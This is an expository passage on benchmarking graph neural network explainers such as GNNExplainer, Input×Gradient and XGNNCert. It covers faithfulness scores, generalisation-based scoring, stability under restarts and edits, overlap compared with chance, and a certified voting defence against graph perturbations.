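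In node classification, edge pertinence was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.86 for Input×Gradient, 0.54 for GNNExplainer and 0.43 for GraphMask. For features, GNNExplainer scored 0.90, close to the best result of 0.94. No explainer was best on every measure, but the paper recommends Input×Gradient as a default because it was among the best in most comparisons and took less than 0.03 seconds per explanation.

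The paper treats 0.5 as the score of a random ranking, but a perfect ranking can also score 0.5 because of the rule on ties. In the four-neighbour example, a good explainer deletes *a* first, which changes the class immediately. A random order begins with *a* or *b* half the time, and this counts as a tie because deleting either one lowers the probability by the same amount. The best possible ranking therefore has a pertinence of 0.5. Comparing explainers on the same predictions is more informative than looking at their distance from 0.5, and in these comparisons GNNExplainer's edge scores are clearly lower than those of the best gradient methods.

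The paper attributes this gap to GNNExplainer and GraphMask lacking access to the network's internals. This cannot be right, since both train their masks with gradients from the network, and GraphMask also reads its internal messages. The gap more likely arises because both methods learn which edges preserve a prediction, while the test gives higher scores to edges whose deletion changes it.

The sign of the scores may matter too. Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by its input, so for an edge of weight 1 the score is the signed gradient. Saliency methods usually discard the sign, and the one in this benchmark had an edge pertinence of only 0.68. Without signs, a ranking can put evidence against the prediction first, which lowers its score on deletion tests.

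### Scoring explanations by generalisation

A proposal from February 2026 asks whether explanations help a new network generalise. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* assumes that the true cause of a label stays the same when other properties of the data change. A network that concentrates on that cause should therefore do better on unfamiliar graphs. The procedure has four steps:

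1. Train an ordinary network on one part of the data, such as the lightest quarter of the molecules, and explain its predictions.
2. Find the connected subgraph that occurs most often in an explainer's results, and mark every match in the training graphs.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on its gradients for all unmarked nodes, so that it relies less on them.
4. Compare both networks on the other parts of the data.

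The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative change in performance:

EGS = 100% × (guided performance − ordinary performance) / ordinary performance

If balanced accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the EGS is 5%. The study trained 11,200 networks with four architectures and eight explainers. In the main results, which used GATs, guidance from known correct explanations gave gains between 0.01% and 10.58%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the study reports the highest score across the remaining parts of the data, not the average. With GINs, even guidance from correct explanations reduced performance in two cases on one molecular dataset.

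Many explainers scored exactly 0 on a synthetic dataset of triangles because of the second step, not their explanations. The most common subgraph was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. Every node was then marked as important, so the penalty had no effect and the new network trained like the ordinary one.

EGS also measures something different from faithfulness. Suppose a network classifies molecules by their size and an explainer correctly reveals this. Training a new network to rely on size would make it generalise badly, so the faithful explanation would get a low EGS. An unfaithful explainer that happened to highlight the nitro group would score better. EGS can therefore help a chemist find the cause of a property, but not an auditor who wants to know how a particular network works.

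### Why the rankings conflict

GNNX-Bench recommends GNNExplainer, Fontanesi and colleagues found it close to random, and *Measuring What Matters* rates it good for features but weak for edges. Input×Gradient is the default choice in *Measuring What Matters*, yet it has a negative EGS on two parts of the MUTAG data. These results can all be correct because the tests measure different things. In the four-neighbour example, a mask learner limited to two edges returns a and b, while a ranking by absolute gradient begins with c. The mask does better on a sufficiency test, but the gradient ranking is better for finding the single most influential edge.

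Rankings also depend on which methods a benchmark includes, and the top method in one may never have been compared with the top method in another. GNNX-Bench covers only perturbation-based methods, so its recommendation doesn't show whether gradients would have done better. *Measuring What Matters* required explainers to handle both classification and regression, to score edges and features, and to have an open-source licence, which excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP.

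Results also depend on the network's architecture. Many comparisons use GCNs, but GINs are much harder to explain, and Fontanesi and colleagues showed that equally accurate architectures can solve the same task in different ways. Averaging over architectures or datasets hides these differences. Larger collections like Tortorella's make the ranking less likely to depend on one unusual dataset, but users still have to decide which kind of test they need.

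Someone choosing an explainer should start with a benchmark that tests the property they need on a similar architecture and task. They can then compare a few candidates on their own network, including signed edge gradients and a random ranking. *Measuring What Matters* suggests using 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment and at least 200 before deployment, because its scores for faithfulness and compactness may not carry over to new data.

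## Testing whether the explanation is stable

A benchmark score is usually an average over many predictions, and it can stay the same while the individual explanations change. Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer selected different edges each time they restarted it on the same network, although the sufficiency of its explanations barely changed. A chemist who gets a nitro group from one run and a carbon ring from the next needs to know whether the explainer is unreliable or whether either structure is enough to produce the network's prediction.

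### Three tests and how to score them

Two explanations can differ because the explainer started from different random numbers, because the graph changed, or because the network changed. Each cause needs its own test:

| Test | What changes | Overlap measure | What low overlap can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The explainer's random seed | Average overlap over all pairs of runs | Unfinished training, or several equally good explanations |
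| Input change | A few edges or features, with the prediction unchanged | Overlap among the edges present in both graphs | A fragile explainer, or a network that now relies on other evidence |
| Retraining | The network's seed or architecture | Overlap between networks, compared with the restart overlap for each network | Networks that solve the task differently |

The most common overlap measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

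J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two ten-edge explanations share five edges, their Jaccard index J is 5/15 = 0.333, although half of each explanation's edges appear in the other. Other papers report the percentage of edges that differ, which would be 50% here.

Both figures need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random choices of k edges from a graph with m edges share k²/m edges on average. For k = 10 and m = 31, that is 3.2 edges and a Jaccard index J of about 0.19. For m = 16, it is 6.25 edges and a J of about 0.45, so on small graphs even an explainer that picks edges at random produces high overlaps.

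*Measuring What Matters* compares whole soft masks instead of selected edges. It scales each mask to length 1 and computes

similarity = 1 − ‖ŝ₁ − ŝ₂‖ / 2

where ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ are the scaled masks from two runs. GNNExplainer's edge masks averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 across the four types of task, which looks excellent. But this measure is very lenient towards flat masks. Suppose every mask value is 0.5 plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two such masks have a similarity of about 0.97, although their rankings of the edges are unrelated. With PyTorch Geometric's starting values for a graph the size of Cora, two masks would score 0.99 before any training. The scale also has no useful zero, since masks without negative values score at least 0.293 even if they have no edge in common. For an explanation that consists of selected edges, the Jaccard index is the safer choice.

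The six gradient and propagation methods in the same benchmark scored 1.00 because they use no random numbers. However, Di Mauro and colleagues note that edges with nearly equal scores can still swap places in the ranking when another computer repeats the calculation.

Chen and colleagues use "stability" differently, to mean how little an explainer's fidelity varies between small and large explanations. Their SeeExplainer comes close to the ideal value of 0, which they attribute to its having no parameter for the explanation's size. This measure doesn't test whether explanations change when the explainer is restarted or the input is edited.

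### Why restarts disagree

In the four-neighbour example, take a size penalty of 0.05 per unit of mask and no entropy penalty. The best mask drops c and d. The score is then 3·(m(a) + m(b)), so the loss depends only on the sum t of the two remaining values:

loss = −ln σ(3t) + 0.05t

The loss is lowest where 3·(1 − σ(3t)) = 0.05, which gives t = 1.36. Any split of 1.36 between a and b gives this same loss, from (1, 0.36) through (0.68, 0.68) to (0.36, 1). A user who keeps only the top edge gets a from the first mask and b from the last, so the Jaccard index between the two explanations is 0.

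The entropy penalty breaks this tie arbitrarily. Suppose training has reached the split (0.70, 0.66) and the user then slowly raises the penalty from 0. The penalty pushes harder on the value further from 0.5, so a rises, and b falls to keep the sum near 1.36. When a is close to 1, b is near 0.36, and the growing penalty pushes it to 0. From (0.66, 0.70), the same process keeps b and removes a. Both outcomes have the same loss, so only the starting point determines which one training reaches. With the full default penalty from the first step, both values can end near 1, as described earlier, so the amount of disagreement also depends on the settings.

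Unfinished training is another cause of instability. For a molecule with 20 atoms, the starting values of M have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the default 100 steps can move each value by only about 1. Adam also takes steps of similar length for strong and weak edges. Suppose two edges both support the prediction and start at M = 0.4 and M = −0.2. They end near 1.4 and 0.8, which correspond to mask values of 0.80 and 0.69. The edge that started higher still ranks first, even if the other contributes far more to the score.

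Training for more steps should make restarts agree if they differ only because training stopped too early, but it won't help if different masks score equally well. In a pilot for their November 2026 paper, Di Mauro and colleagues trained GNNExplainer masks for up to 1,600 steps, 16 times the usual number. They could not confirm that the rankings had converged at any length they tried, and restarts still disagreed substantially.

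Restarting the explainer changes neither the network nor the graph, so the explainer is the direct cause of any difference between the resulting explanations. If both explanations pass the same faithfulness test, the network has interchangeable evidence, and the explainer's only shortcoming is that it returned one answer where two exist. If one passes and the other fails, the optimisation is unreliable.

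### Restarts compared with chance

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, ran GNNExplainer five times on five graph-classification datasets with known answers. Three contain synthetic graphs with a planted house, diamond or wheel, and two contain molecules, where the answer is a benzene ring or a combination of fluoride and carbonyl groups. Two runs differed in 36.8% to 76.9% of the explanation's edges.

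The table compares these results with what random choices of the same size would give. The chance columns are estimates from each dataset's average graph size. They assume that the edge counts for molecules include each bond twice, which fits graphs with about 21 atoms and 44 edges.

| Dataset | Edges that differ | By chance | Accuracy | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 36.8% | 61% | 0.624 | 0.39 |
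| Diamond | 64.0% | 64% | 0.368 | 0.36 |
| Wheel | 51.6% | 43% | 0.475 | 0.57 |
| Benzene | 72.6% | 73% | 0.276 | 0.27 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 76.9% | 78% | 0.226 | 0.22 |

Only the house results are clearly better than chance. The wheel results are slightly worse than chance, but graphs that contain a wheel are probably larger than the dataset's average, which would bring the chance figures closer to the measured ones. On four of the five datasets, edges chosen at random would have matched the known answer about as often, so equally good alternatives are unlikely to explain the disagreement. GNNExplainer seems to have found almost nothing on those datasets, at least with the settings used.

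Kosan and colleagues got better results with ten-edge explanations. GNNExplainer's average Jaccard index across three seeds ranged from 0.18 on IMDB-B to 0.80 on AIDS, a dataset of small molecules. Both figures are above chance, which is about 0.05 for IMDB-B and 0.45 for AIDS. GNNExplainer was still the least stable of the five explainers on most datasets. Since its sufficiency varied little, Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist and that none is complete.

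### Small changes to the input

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, call an explanation stable if it stays within a small distance of the explanation for a slightly altered node. The alterations are small changes to the node's features or a few rewired edges, and they should leave the prediction unchanged. For plain gradients and GraphMask, the paper derives upper bounds of the form

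change in explanation ≤ γ · change in input

This is a Lipschitz bound with constant γ. For GraphMask, the "input" is the pair of node representations used to compute a gate, and γ depends on the weights of the layers that compute it. Another bound, for GraphLIME, depends on the noise added to the graph.

The four-neighbour example has a simple bound of this kind. The gradient of the probability with respect to edge a is three times the slope of the sigmoid. That slope changes by at most 0.0962 per unit of score, so the gradient changes by at most 0.289 per unit. If an edit lowers the score from 2 to 1.9, the gradient can change by at most 0.029, and it actually rises by 0.025, from 0.315 to 0.340.

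The paper's bound for gradients assumes only that the activation function is Lipschitz continuous, but it also needs the function's slope to change gradually. ReLU is Lipschitz continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, so a tiny edit can change a gradient by a fixed amount. A bound on scores also doesn't guarantee that the selected edges stay the same. If edges a and b score 3.01 and 3.00 before an edit and 3.00 and 3.01 after it, the scores have hardly moved, but a one-edge explanation switches from a to b.

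Agarwal and colleagues prove no such bound for GNNExplainer, and one would be hard to find because a tiny edit could move the optimiser between the two corners above, from a to b. In their experiments, each explainer marked the top 25% of edges or features, and they measured instability as the normalised distance between the explanations before and after an edit. Two random choices of a quarter of the edges disagree, on average, on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 of all edges. GNNExplainer scored 0.375 on a graph of credit customers and 0.376 on a large citation network, so its explanations before and after an edit overlapped no more than random ones.

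GNNExplainer's explanations might have varied as much between runs on the unedited graph, so the edits may not be responsible for these scores. A restart test is needed first to measure that variation, and only disagreement beyond that level counts against the explainer's response to edits. Integrated Gradients has no random start, so its results are easier to interpret. Its feature scores had an instability of 0.372 on the citation network, also close to chance, and the edits must have caused that change.

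Kosan and colleagues added increasing numbers of random edges between unconnected nodes and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the explanations before and after overlapped. Explainers that apply a trained scoring rule to each new graph, such as PGExplainer and RCExplainer, were consistently more stable than GNNExplainer and CF², which run a new optimisation for each explanation. Overlap was lower on IMDB-B, whose dense graphs offer more possible explanations. They also tested changes to node features, and GNNExplainer was the least stable.

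An explanation should sometimes change even though the prediction does not. For the network that needs only one of two nitro groups to predict "mutagenic", an edit that destroys the first group leaves the probability at 0.953, but all the evidence now lies in the second group. If a faithful explanation showed only the first group before the edit, it must show the second afterward, and the Jaccard index between the two explanations is 0. Comparing occlusion scores before and after the edit can help identify such cases. If the scores hardly change but the mask does, the explainer is the likely cause.

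Deliberately chosen edits to the graph are a harder test than random ones. Li and colleagues report that a few such edits can replace much of an explanation while the prediction stays correct, and that existing defences do not reliably prevent this. An unchanged prediction therefore does not show that an explanation is safe from tampering. This vulnerability matters when the person who supplies the graph benefits from a particular explanation.

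### Retrained networks

Equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence, such as the nitro group after one training run and the amino group after another. Faithful explanations of two such networks would share no edges, which would correctly reflect the difference between the networks.

*GRAFT* (2026), which identifies the features a network relies on across a whole dataset, measured how much the selected features overlap when the network is retrained with a new seed. The Jaccard index was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but only 0.11 for a GAT on CiteSeer, another citation network. *GRAFT* recommends comparing explanations across several architectures to find the features that matter in all of them.

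Restart noise can hide such differences between networks. Kosan and colleagues compared explanations of a GCN with those of three other architectures, again using ten edges per explanation. The table gives averages of their results and a chance level estimated from the average graph size.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer, restarts | GNNExplainer, architectures | RCExplainer, restarts | RCExplainer, architectures | Chance |
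|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| MUTAG | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

For GNNExplainer, switching to another architecture lowered the overlap between explanations barely more than restarting the explainer did, so the low overlap between architectures is not evidence that they work differently. RCExplainer's overlap on Proteins, however, fell from 0.88 between restarts to 0.40 between architectures, although all four networks were about 84% accurate. This drop probably reflects differences between the networks.

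### Trading stability against fidelity

An explainer can also include stability in its objective. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, from September 2026, describes a method that lets users set weights for fidelity, interpretability and stability. The method first explains the graph and several altered copies of it, using only fidelity and interpretability. It then searches for a subgraph of the original graph that scores well on both and resembles the explanations from the first stage.

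The trade-off between stability and fidelity depended on the dataset. On MUTAG, the two rose and fell together, so changing the weight on stability made almost no difference. On BA-2Motif, a higher weight tended to lower interpretability, which was closely tied to fidelity there. According to the paper, this happened because the second stage produced hybrids of several first-stage explanations.

Hybrid explanations are a risk whenever evidence is redundant. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and an explanation is limited to two bonds. Half the time, the explanations of the molecule's altered copies select one group, and otherwise they select the other. A hybrid with one bond from each group resembles both explanations equally well. But if a group counts only when both its bonds are present, the hybrid contains no complete group, and the network gives it a probability of 0.047 for "mutagenic".

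The paper acknowledges that a stable explanation need not be faithful when a dataset has several distinguishing patterns. Its stability score multiplies each similarity by the fidelity and interpretability of the explanation from the altered copy, so part of the agreement between stability and fidelity on MUTAG comes from the formula. On the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes, the new method was more stable than SubgraphX under one similarity measure and less stable under another.

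### Averaging over restarts

*Measuring What Matters* advises users to run GNNExplainer and GraphMask several times before relying on their scores. In the four-neighbour example, suppose half the runs return neighbour a and half return neighbour b. The average mask is then (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This is more informative than either run because it shows that both neighbours can support the prediction.

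The average alone does not show how a and b are related, because it would also be (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) if half the runs returned both edges and the other half returned no edges. Counting how often the two edges appear together distinguishes these cases. Edges that often appear separately but never together are probably interchangeable, and the user should report them as alternatives.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often an edge appears in the explanation. If an edge appears in half of all possible runs, its observed frequency has a standard error of 0.22 over five runs, 0.11 over 20 and 0.05 over 100. Each run requires a full optimisation, so 20 runs take 20 times as long as one. Fixing the random seed takes less computation and makes the result reproducible, but it only hides the different explanations that other seeds might produce.

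Averaging removes random variation but not systematic error. Every run in the example drops c, so the average also omits the evidence against "+". In a related approach, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* uses inconsistencies in an explainer's own output to remove noise from edge scores. The paper reports generally better explanations but cautions that the procedure does not guarantee trustworthy ones.

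### A guarantee from voting

Li and colleagues' method, XGNNCert, guarantees that part of an explanation will survive a limited number of edits, however cleverly someone chooses them. For graph classification, it works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of T groups, using only the nodes' numbers. The default is T = 70.
2. For each group, XGNNCert builds a hybrid graph. It contains the real edges in that group, plus every possible edge, real or not, from about 30% of the other groups.
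3. The network classifies each hybrid, and the majority class becomes the prediction.
4. An explainer scores the edges of each hybrid that received the majority class. An edge gets a vote if it ranks in the top 30% there.
5. The k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

Adding or deleting an edge changes only the hybrid for that edge's group, because the edges a hybrid takes from other groups are the same whether or not they exist in the input. M edits can therefore change at most M votes for any class or edge.

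Suppose 45 hybrids vote for "mutagenic" and 25 for "harmless". After nine edits, the worst case is 36 to 34, so the prediction is still "mutagenic". Ten edits could produce a tie.

Now suppose the five edges of the explanation have 20, 18, 15, 12 and 10 votes. Their strongest competitors, including edges that an attacker could add, have 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3. For fewer than three of the original edges to remain, three competitors must enter the explanation. The third-strongest competitor, with 5 votes, would then have to catch up with the third-strongest original edge, with 15. Each edit can narrow this gap of 10 by at most two votes, so four edits leave a gap of at least 2, while five could close it. The same reasoning gives the other limits:

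| Original edges guaranteed to remain | Gap in votes | Edits tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 − 7 = 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 − 4 = 14 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 8 |

The class vote tolerates nine edits, which is more than any of these limits, so the prediction is also safe. The guarantee assumes that an attacker does not delete edges from the explanation itself, because such deletions would be easy to notice.

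On the house dataset, XGNNCert could guarantee that at least two edges of the explanation remained after an average of 6.2 edits. That is many edits for graphs with about 16 edges, but two edges are only a small part of a house. Two deliberately chosen edits changed between 0% and 7.4% of XGNNCert's explanation edges, depending on the dataset, compared with 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

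The guarantee comes with lower accuracy, especially on molecules. With PGExplainer as the explainer and T = 70, the share of correct edges fell from 0.740 to 0.725 on the house dataset, from 0.552 to 0.468 on Benzene and from 0.531 to 0.373 on the fluoride and carbonyl dataset. The GCN's accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points across the five datasets. XGNNCert also runs the explainer up to 70 times for each graph, although it can do these runs in parallel.

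Voting does not solve the restart problem, because the proof requires an unchanged hybrid to produce unchanged votes, and GNNExplainer ensures this only if the user fixes its seeds. Li and colleagues excluded GNNExplainer from their main experiments because of its instability. XGNNCert also introduces another source of variation, since renumbering a molecule's atoms assigns its bonds to different groups. Over five random numberings, the standard deviation of explanation accuracy was 0.007 on Benzene and 0.037 on the fluoride and carbonyl dataset.

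XGNNCert is stable partly because many of its votes do not depend on the graph's edges. A graph with 16 edges can put real edges in at most 16 of the 70 groups. The hybrids for the other 54 or more groups consist entirely of edges that XGNNCert would include for any graph with the same nodes. Their votes cannot change when someone edits an edge, but they also carry no information about which edges the graph has.

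### Why a constant explanation is perfectly stable

In the four-neighbour example, an explainer that always returned d would pass all three tests, as long as no edit removed d. It would still be useless, because d has no influence on the prediction.

Similar results occur in practice. *GRAFT* includes a baseline that selects features by how frequent they are in the data, without using the network. The baseline's Jaccard index across retrained networks is exactly 1.00, higher than most of the results for *GRAFT* itself. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on the citation network, GraphMask had the lowest instability of all the methods, at 0.125, but the highest unfaithfulness, at 0.586. Randomly chosen edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.431.

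Overlap is worth comparing only between explainers that have beaten a random choice of edges on a faithfulness test. A user who runs GNNExplainer 20 times can apply that test to each explanation, discard those that fail, and measure the overlap among the rest.
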